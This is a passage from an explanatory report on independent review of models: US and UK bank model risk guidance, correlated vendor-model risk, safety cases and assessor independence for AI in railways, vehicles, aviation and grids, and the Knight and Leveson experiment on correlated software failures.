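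Ongoing monitoring looks for changes in products, customers or markets. Say the bank starts taking applications through a phone app, and the share of applicants with less than a year in their job rises from 10% to 25%. Defaults take months to appear, so the bank first compares the new applicants with the old ones. A common measure is the population stability index, which adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) across the groups:

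0.15 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.10) − 0.15 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.16

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index above 0.1 deserves a closer look, and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift in the distribution of applicants. The index gives early warning that the applicants have changed, but it doesn't measure whether the model does worse on them.

None of this covers the applicants the bank refused, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. If the model wrongly rates freelancers as too risky, the bank refuses them, and checking the model against the bank's own loan outcomes won't reveal the mistake. The developer, the validator and the examiner all use the same loan records, much as the reviewers of the sepsis alert all used the same discharge codes. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. That would cost money,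 and a validator would need a lot of influence to get the lending department to agree.

### Effective challenge

In SR 26-2, the agencies ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Better Markets mentions a case where the reviewer seems to have lacked that standing. An independent monitor spent several years reviewing a large AI lending platform and found gaps in approval rates for Black applicants that were "statistically and practically significant", but the company declined to adopt an available model that discriminated less.

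Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation also depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. There is a good argument for this, since a separate validation department can approve models without proper scrutiny, and a smaller bank may have only a few people who understand a given model. American Banker's opinion piece points out that Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal audit were not designed to challenge anyone. The change from 2011 is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 already called for judging independence by actions and outcomes, though it also called for validators to have no stake in the result.

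An examiner can read an organisation chart in minutes, but judging the rigour of a validation means redoing part of it. If the validator reports to the head of lending, the report may look thorough and still leave out the awkward question about freelancers. The agencies recognise this risk and list misaligned incentives between development and validation groups among the conflicts a bank should manage. Their wording seems right about what makes a validation good, but it gives outsiders little help in telling a good one from a bad one.

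Examiners may also look less closely at validation in future. In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. This could free examiners to study the models that matter most, but it could also lead them to overlook weak validation, which is mainly a process problem until loans go bad. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, saying the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

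### Internal audit

Under SR 26-2, internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow the policies. They generally don't repeat the development or validation work. For the credit-scoring model, an internal auditor might check whether it appears in the bank's inventory, whether its materiality rating makes sense, whether the validator saw the training data, and whether the developers fixed what the validator found.

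An audit like this can catch a skipped validation or an ignored warning, but it doesn't reassess the model itself. An auditor who doesn't rerun any numbers will usually miss what the validator missed. Bankers often call developers and business staff, risk managers, and internal auditors the "three lines of defence". Only the first two served as a defence against the mistake about freelancers, and both used the same loans.

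### Models from vendors

Many banks buy their models. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology as proprietary, but they still want the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, to monitor it, and to compare its output with outcomes. If the bank in the example had bought its credit-scoring model, reviewers might only be able to check its conceptual soundness by reading the vendor's documents, and they would have to rely mostly on outcomes analysis.

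That is a reasonable substitute at a big bank, but it works badly at a small one. With 400 loans and a predicted default rate of 2%, a small bank expects 8 defaults, give or take about 3. If the true rate is 3%, it should expect 12, which is easy to mistake for bad luck. Fifty such banks using the same score would have 20,000 loans, and at the true rate they should expect 600 defaults instead of the predicted 400. That gap would be much harder to attribute to chance, but no single bank has the data to detect it.

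The vendor has less to lose from a fault than the bank does. American Banker's piece says vendor contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees. Better Markets warns that a vendor may also change its model without notice, so that the bank's validation no longer describes the model it uses. Before SR 26-2 came out, the CBA (2025), a trade group for consumer banks, asked regulators to explain how their guidance on model risk and on outside suppliers applied to AI.

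### Generative AI and the limits of enforcement

SR 26-2 met only part of that request. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other machine learning is still covered. If a bank replaced its credit-scoring model with a language model that read applicants' bank statements, SR 26-2 would no longer cover its credit decisions, even though the applicants and the money at stake were the same. Banks may well do something like this. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's view that banks may consider expanding generative and agentic AI into "material financial decisions".

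Supporters of the exclusion argue that the technology moves too fast for any fixed framework. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that SR 26-2 accounts for the risk of not using models, while the old guidance dealt with the risk of using bad ones. The earlier American Banker piece agrees that forcing language models into SR 11-7 was slowing careful projects, but objects that regulators removed one framework without supplying another. Better Markets argues that the most consequential forms of AI are now the least covered.

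In April, the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In September, an umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

The OCC's own examiner framework followed on 4 November. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Under the framework, uses with worse potential consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more human oversight and more independent validation. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that banks may adapt the scope, frequency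 and independence of their checks to factors such as how fast a model changes and how much they rely on an outside supplier. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, so banks still have no standard to meet for generative AI.

SR 26-2 has little direct force, even for the models it covers. Failing to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", though the agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The legal case for limiting its force is fairly strong, because guidance is not supposed to bind banks as a regulation would. The GAO, the government's auditor, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label. Banks had also read requirements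 into SR 11-7 that it did not contain, and in 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that it did not require annual validation.

This probably hurts validators. A validator who wanted a model fixed could once warn the lending department that examiners would object, but that threat is now weaker. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, so examiners lost the document most relevant to the example above.

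### Britain's SS1/23

The Bank of England's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, took a stricter approach in SS1/23, published in 2023. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only complex ones, and no fixed rules | Quantitative methods, including those with qualitative outputs |
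| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope | No exclusion |
| Validators | No responsibility for building or using the model | Independent enough to be objective; rigour matters more than structure | A validation function independent of the developers |
| Who answers for it | The board and senior management | Whoever the bank assigns | A named senior manager |
| Force | Guidance that examiners largely treated as expected practice | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Supervisory expectations |

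A language model that sorts loan applicants into "approve", "refer" and "decline" could fall under SS1/23, and a particular executive would have to answer for how the bank manages its models. The British approach makes it harder for a bank to leave a consequential system unchecked, but it doesn't make the system easier to validate. A British validator can see no more of a vendor's model than an American one can.

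### Common assumptions inside one bank

SR 26-2 asks banks to consider the aggregate risk from their models as well as the risk from each one. It attributes aggregate risk to interactions and dependencies among models, to shared assumptions, data or methodologies, and to anything else that could damage several models' outputs at once.

Suppose the bank feeds the same unemployment forecast into its models for scoring credit, setting aside money for losses, and testing whether its capital would survive a recession. Each model could pass its own validation even if the forecast were wrong. The bank expects 2% of its $4 billion in loans to default and expects to lose half the value of those loans, so it sets aside $40 million. Unemployment turns out much worse than forecast, 4% of the loans default, and the bank loses $80 million. The recession test should have prepared the bank for this, but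 it started from the same forecast and was also too mild.

A good model inventory would show that the three models share a forecast, and the bank could then try a different one. This is probably the most useful idea in SR 26-2 for anyone worried about shared blind spots, but the agencies give it only a few sentences and don't explain how to measure the overlap. The OCC's November framework is weaker still, since it states that it does not require banks to aggregate the risk from AI. That seems a mistake when a bank uses one language model to read loan applications, flag fraud and draft its validation reports.

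### The same models at many firms

Banks can also share assumptions with each other, which increasingly worries financial authorities. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in its 2024 annual report that wide use of the same few algorithms could worsen herding and fire sales. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that shared weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit.

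The European Central Bank returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that firms using the same technology could face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. For example, a bank's credit scorer and an asset manager's trading tool could go wrong together if both run on one supplier's model.

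The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has mostly written for individual firms. The FSB (2026) put out 12 voluntary "sound practices" for adopting AI for comment in June and finalised them in October. They cover governance, the management of AI from development to use, and cyber and supplier risks. The GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, wants them to stay general and not become prescriptive rules.

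Better Markets objects that no list of practices for individual firms can manage correlated behaviour, because no single firm can see it from the inside. It cites a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025 that forced about $19.3 billion of liquidations as an example of the danger. The argument is stronger than this example, since automatic selling by heavily indebted traders can produce a crash even if no two of them use the same model.

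Suppose each of ten banks has a 10% chance of badly misjudging loans to freelancers. If each bank built its own model and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong at once is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten bought the same model, and it is wrong for either all of them or none, that chance is 10%. An examiner at any one bank finds a 10% risk either way, and even a thorough examination of that bank's files would not show the difference.

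Markets add a further problem, because firms' actions affect each other's results. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell $200 million of bonds if prices start swinging sharply, in a market that normally trades $5 billion a day. Each fund's validator assumes that other firms will trade normally, calculates that the sale would be 4% of a day's volume, and reasonably concludes that the fund could sell without moving the price much. But if the ten funds' models react to the same signal, the funds will try to sell $2 billion together, which is 40% of a normal day's volume, probably on a day when buyers are scarce.

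Someone who can look across firms might spot this. A supervisor could ask every bank which outside models it uses and for what, pool the outcomes for a widely used credit score, or run one stress scenario through many firms' models. It would then count fifty banks' validations of one vendor's score as much closer to one review than to fifty. But the FSB found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI.

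British and EU law now gives authorities some direct oversight of technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance. The main aim is to keep services running, but a supplier's service can run without interruption while its model makes the same mistake at every bank that uses it. Officials have also focused largely on outages and attacks. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). A shared error in credit scores is harder to notice than an outage and may stay hidden until the loans default.

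## How is AI in transport, energy and other infrastructure assured?

A bank can compare its credit model with thousands of defaults a year, but a railway may go for years without a serious collision. Engineers who build trains, aircraft and power stations therefore can't rely mainly on counting past failures. They write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and someone else then checks it for flaws.

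The method is older than machine learning. It works best when engineers understand how each part of a system behaves and why, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

### A safety case for a train's obstacle detector

A railway might want to run driverless trains on a rural line at up to 80 km/h. A machine-learned detector would monitor the track through cameras and laser sensors, and apply the emergency brake when it finds a person, a car or a fallen tree.

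A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. Koopman (2021) gives a small example for a car. The main claim, that the car avoids pedestrians, rests on smaller claims that it detects them, steers around them, and stops if it can't steer around them. A train can't steer, so its safety case depends on detecting pedestrians and stopping.

The engineers first fix the operating conditions, often called the operational design domain. In this case, they choose this one line, by day or night, in rain but not in snow or fog. Then they calculate the range the detector needs. At 80 km/h the train covers 22 metres a second. If the brakes reduce its speed by 0.9 metres per second every second, it needs 22.2² ÷ (2 × 0.9), or about 274 metres, to stop. A one-second reaction time adds another 22 metres, so the detector has to find obstacles about 300 metres away.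 Wet leaves on the rails might cut the braking rate to 0.6, which would increase the required range to about 430 metres. To stop within 300 metres in leaf season, the train would have to slow to about 65 km/h.

The next step is hazard analysis, a search for ways the system could hurt someone. The detector could miss an obstacle or find it too late. It could also brake for a shadow and throw standing passengers to the floor. If, for example, a large obstacle appears in front of a train once in 10,000 operating hours, and the railway will accept one collision from a missed obstacle in 10 million hours, the detector can miss at most one obstacle in 1,000.

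The top claim is that, in the stated conditions, a train hits an obstacle it could have stopped for less than once in 10 million hours. It might rest on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assessor's questions |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers found all the serious hazards | Workshops; records of past collisions | Did anyone who drives this line attend? |
| Large obstacles appear at most once in 10,000 hours | Ten years of drivers' reports | Do drivers report obstacles they didn't hit? |
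| The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 at 300 metres | 3,000 staged trials with dummies and no misses | Do the dummies look like people lying down, or in dark clothes? Did the developer train on the same dummies? |
| The train stops within 300 metres | Brake tests on dry and wet rails | Did anyone test in leaf season? |
| The train slows down or stops in fog, in snow or with a dirty lens | Tests with artificial fog and smeared lenses | What recognises the fog, and how often does it fail? |

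The third claim is probably the weakest. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish a claim about something measured from the useful claim that engineers draw from it. For example, engineers may measure that a detector found all 3,000 dummies and conclude that it misses at most one real obstacle in 1,000. That conclusion follows only if the dummies are representative of real obstacles. An assessor who repeats the trials with the same dummies will confirm the measurement but will not test whether the dummies are representative.

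In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, anyone can attach doubts, called "defeaters", to any part of the argument, such as "children are shorter than every dummy in the trials". The engineers must then refute each one with evidence or accept it openly as a remaining risk. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that some of the people raising doubts come from outside the developer and have the explicit job of finding flaws.

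If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for a fragment of a real template with seven components, and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this multiplication but no longer do for general use, because it gives a low answer for almost any long argument and doesn't account for how the claims relate to each other. It is still a useful warning for the train, whose case needs all five claims to hold.

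### How independent must the assessor be?

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, ties the assessor's independence to how much depends on the system. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency brake, each level sets a range for how often it may fail when needed. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's minimum requirements for the assessor:

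| Level | Tolerated failures when needed | Who may assess it |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | An independent person, or preferably a department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | An independent department, or preferably an organisation |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An independent organisation |

The train's detector would sit at the bottom edge of SIL 3. (Railways have their own standards, which use the same kind of levels.)

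An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. In a version of the scheme for American mines, Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, define an independent person as someone with no direct responsibility for the work under review. Their "third party" can be a division or subsidiary, provided it has separate management and resources. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required For Functional* reproduces the International Electrotechnical Commission's own answer, which also lets a company use a suitably separate internal organisation. A large train maker could therefore meet even the SIL 4 requirement by using an organisation within its own corporate group.

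Sammarco and Fries also list reasons to choose a more independent assessor, including complex designs, new technology and a lack of service history. A learned detector has all three, so the stricter option at each level seems right for it.

Companies often think about assessor independence too late. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that an arrangement good enough for SIL 2 may fail at SIL 3, and that by the time a company notices, its assessors may already be working inside the project team. The warning is plausible, though Intertek has an interest in making it because it sells independent assessments.

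The grading is more precise than anything in the banking or medical rules, but it doesn't guarantee a thorough review. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen describes a typical assessment as spot checks of the main documents plus interviews. One or two people prepare for a few days and then visit for a day or two. In that time they can notice that nobody held a hazard workshop, but they are unlikely to find a gap in a million training images.

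The mining guidance goes further in that the assessor chooses and watches some of the tests, and the assessment covers a particular model of machine at a particular mine. A hospital would benefit from a similar assessment, since the FDA clears a program a single time, for all the hospitals that might buy it.

### What UL 4600 requires of autonomous vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles published in 2020, sets rules for the safety case and leaves the vehicle's design to its maker. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, most of the standard's 281 pages list things a developer might forget, from lightning to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. The developer must deal with each item or explain why it doesn't apply. The list helps because two teams with the same training are likely to forget the same things, though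 no list will include everything.

UL states that the standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark for safety. Two companies could both conform to it while aiming for very different crash rates.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee. The *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the text, explains that this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. People with expertise from the development team do the substantive technical assessment. So the reviewer with more independence checks the structure of the argument, and the reviewers with less of it judge whether the argument is any good. (The answers date from 2021. UL lists external and independent assessment among the subjects that the second edition revised in 2022.)

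The developer doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside. Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

The best idea in UL 4600 may be safety performance indicators, measurements that test the safety case after the vehicle enters service. Edge Case Research (2020) lists what they should check, including whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. For the train, one indicator could be the distance at which the detector first reports an obstacle. If that is often 220 metres instead of 300, the safety case is wrong, and the railway can find out before anyone gets hurt. But an indicator based on the detector's own reports won't include obstacles the detector missed.

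### How many failure-free hours are enough?

The lower the failure rate engineers need to demonstrate, the longer they must test a system. If a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives t = ln(20) ÷ λ, or about 3 ÷ λ hours.

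| Target: less than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, derive the figure for airliners in the last row from the rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. They also point out that if a system has run for n hours without failing and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about 50%. A 50% chance of running the next billion hours without failing would therefore take a billion hours of testing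 without a failure, or about 115,000 years.

American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has fewer than 10 per billion miles, its maker would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A big fleet can drive that far, but its software will have changed many times by then.

Aircraft makers can begin with less testing because they also examine the design thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that this examination leaves engineers 95% confident that the design contains no faults. Under a cautious form of Bayesian reasoning, n failure-free hours then support a prediction of about 10n more. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough to begin with. If that year also passes without failure, its hours support a prediction for the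 next year, when aircraft will fly more. The first passengers take a somewhat greater risk than later ones, but the risk is tolerable if the 95% confidence is justified.

Nobody has good grounds for the 95% confidence in a neural network. Engineers get that confidence by reading the design and working out what it does in every case, which they can't do with millions of learned weights. A tester who has only test results must therefore go back to the figures in the table.

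The train's detector is an easier case because its target is one miss in 1,000 obstacles. By the same formula, 3,000 trials without a miss are enough, and a single miss raises the number to about 4,700. The trials have to be staged, because a train would take 30 million operating hours to encounter 3,000 real obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even a modest target like this requires test cases that match real use and a correct judgement of whether each test passed. The second requirement is the reference standard again, which is where the sepsis alert failed.

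Retraining makes it harder to show that a device is proven in use. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certifier exida that a device should first have 30 million hours of use across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to collect those hours, and a software upgrade can make the earlier data invalid. At that rate, a detector retrained every six months would never qualify if each retraining invalidated the earlier data.

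### Where AI assurance might go wrong

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) compares AI with flight controls. To build flight controls, engineers describe the environment and what the system should do in it, search for hazards, set safety requirements, and check that these cover the hazards. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, verify it against the specification, and present the whole argument in a safety case.

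Verification has worked well in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute no accident of a modern aircraft to faulty verification. They trace the failures to incomplete requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX and its reliance on a single sensor.

Machine learning makes it harder to check software against written rules. An engineer can write down when a brake controller should act on falling air pressure, and a colleague can check the code against that rule, but nobody can write a complete rule for which camera images contain a person. A person detector's behaviour comes from its training images, so adding 10,000 pictures of snowy track could also change how it responds in summer. Training sets are often so large that another AI system labels them, and the detector then learns that system's mistakes too.

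In a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Because the label kept changing, the system never correctly predicted her path. The car would still have passed a test that measured only whether its sensors had detected something.

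Bloomfield and Rushby identify three ways AI assurance can fail. It can address the wrong risks, address the right risks with methods that are too weak, or fail to explain its claims to the public. On the first, they criticize international commitments on AI safety for concentrating on malicious users of future systems and neglecting ordinary faults in everyday products, where a small risk can become intolerable once millions of copies exist. On the second, they argue that random testing and red-teaming (having people try to make a system misbehave) give very low confidence.

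One way to assure AI in infrastructure is to rely less on the learned part. A conventional "guard", simple enough to verify, monitors the AI and overrides it when it is about to do something unsafe. On an electricity grid, an AI model might propose a switching plan that puts 450 megawatts on a line rated for 500. An ordinary power-flow program calculates that the line would carry 560 megawatts if a neighbouring line failed, and rejects the plan. The guard needs no machine learning because engineers know the physics, but it does need correct data about the state of the grid.

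Guarding the train is harder, because a guard that checks for missed obstacles must be able to detect them itself. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that self-driving cars have the same problem. A simple emergency brake can be verified but reacts crudely, and a better one would use machine learning and need its own guard. A second detector of a different design would probably help, but nobody can say how much without knowing how often both detectors miss the same obstacle.

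Sometimes it is easier to make the detector's task less demanding. If the railway fences the line and obstacles become ten times rarer, the detector can miss one obstacle in 100 and the train will still meet its target. The requirement drops from SIL 3 to the edge of SIL 2, and a fence is much easier to inspect than a neural network.

Their argument against testing is strongest for very rare catastrophes. They accept that testing and operating experience, with some analysis, can support a plausible safety case for modest targets. A lot of AI in infrastructure, such as software that schedules maintenance, only has to meet modest targets.

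### Who has to approve AI in each sector?

The rules differ a lot in how much they leave to the company:

| Sector | Outside approval | What the company judges itself |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The aviation authority certifies each type of aircraft | Much of the detailed checking in the US, where the FAA can delegate it to manufacturers' staff |
| Road vehicles, US | No federal approval before sale; some states require permits | Whether the vehicle meets federal standards, and whether to follow UL 4600 |
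| Road vehicles, EU | A national authority approves each type of vehicle | The first assessment of the vehicle's safety |
| Nuclear power | The regulator licenses the plant and approves major safety changes | Whether a smaller change needs approval, under American rules |
| Electricity grid, North America | Auditors check compliance with reliability and security standards | Whether an AI model is good enough to use |

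**Aviation.** Authorities certify whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and consider software only as part of one of these. Assessors therefore always review an AI component in a specific setting with specific hazards. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more autonomous ones for later. EASA's approach, called learning assurance, partly replaces the missing specification with requirements on data. The developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the data cover them, and tests the model on data kept apart from training.

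In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in flight. The distinction seems sensible, because an assessor can at least test a fixed model. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses. For unmanned aircraft, an industry standard already endorses the kind of guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

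**Road vehicles.** American carmakers certify their own vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* states that no mandatory federal regulations apply specifically to autonomous vehicles and that companies follow the UL 4600 safety standard voluntarily. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) judges the two main older car standards insufficient for highly automated driving. One covers faulty electronics, and the other covers functions that fall short even when nothing is faulty.

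A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would change this for trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement, it would require manufacturers to show in a safety case that an automated truck is at least as safe as one without the automated system. This would be real progress if a regulator reads the safety cases critically, but if manufacturers only have to keep them on file, the bill would mostly make UL 4600's private process compulsory.

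**Nuclear power.** The American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024. They would judge a system by how autonomous it is and how bad the consequences would be if it failed. Existing rules make it hard to put a learned model in charge of shutting down a reactor. British regulators, for example, expect evidence that the supplier built safety software well, and they also expect people independent of the supplier to check it. An AI tool that searches maintenance records attracts far less scrutiny, although a wrong answer could still lead a technician to skip an inspection.

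Auditors in North America check whether electricity grid companies follow mandatory reliability standards, but they don't normally retest the companies' forecasting models. A company could pass its audit with a model that underestimates demand in every heatwave. Under Europe's AI Act, providers of AI safety components for the grid will assess those components themselves.

The most direct official advice for operators is a set of principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published it in December 2025. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and ensure that systems can fail safely. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They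 also want operators to find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment, since a routine upgrade may add AI to a plant without anyone having decided to use it.

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't require an outside assessor. A water company that follows it would test its own model, judge the results and decide when to switch the model off. The company's engineers know its pumps better than an outside assessor would, but they may also share the model developer's assumptions about normal operation.

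## Why do separate reviewers miss the same faults?

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether its misses are independent of the first's, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. If two obstacle detectors on a train each miss one obstacle in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers hoped to get very reliable programs by relying on this kind of independence, and the best early evidence on whether it holds comes from an experiment that tested their assumption.

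### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. Related designs were in use by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if two programs disagreed. Some enthusiasts thought voting would make up for mediocre versions, and one proposal was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

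All of this relied on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar echoes against fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a certain size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from one specification, which the researchers had improved after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

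Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different 200 for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently. On two of those 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once.

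In some pairs of programs, every test that made one fail also made the other fail. One program written in Virginia failed 323 times, and one written across the country in Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about 0.3 failures, but they shared all 323.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is 0°, but forgot that they also do at 180°. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused either mistake. They suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch simple slips, such as typing *i* instead of *j*, and leave the misconceptions that people share.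 They also suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### Was the experiment fair?

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, eventually answered them point by point:

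- **The programmers were only students.** So were those in the critics' own experiments. One of the Irvine participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that program still failed on some of the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with none.
- **The programs had too little testing.** The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests. The average program failed on 7 cases in 10,000, compared with 27 in 100 in one of the UCLA experiments (although the UCLA cases may have been unusually hard).
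- **The problem was too small.** The critics' latest specification had 64 pages, and this one had six. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification had dictated algorithms and so left less room for the versions to differ.
- **Other experiments found few identical faults.** But those experiments hadn't tested whether the failures were independent. Two programs can fail on the same input because of quite different mistakes in different places.

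Their best answer to the critics was a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was on the team. The programs' failures were again not independent.

In the narrow dispute, Knight and Leveson seem clearly right. They answered the objection about program size least well, since nobody had repeated the test on a large program, but they had already warned in their original paper that the result might not extend to other applications.

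Extra versions of a program can still help when their failures are not independent. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reanalysed existing data and reported that three programs voting together failed about 19 times less often, on average, than one program alone. With independent failures, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. A 19-fold improvement is still well worth having, but a claim to a regulator that assumed independence would greatly overstate it.

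When two of these programs give different wrong answers, the disagreement is a warning. There is no such warning when two auditors miss the same fault, because neither reports it and their reports agree, even if they missed it for different reasons.

### Uneven difficulty is enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before these results, gives a theory that explains them. The theory is about programs and inputs, but the same argument applies to reviewers and faults.

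Pick a reviewer at random from everyone who might do the job, and let θ(x) be the chance that this reviewer misses fault x. Some faults are harder to find than others, so θ varies from fault to fault. Its average over all faults, E[θ], is the reviewers' ordinary miss rate, p. Now pick two reviewers separately and keep them apart:

1. For any one fault x, their misses are independent, so the chance that both miss it is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
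2. Over all faults, the chance that both miss is the average of that, E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

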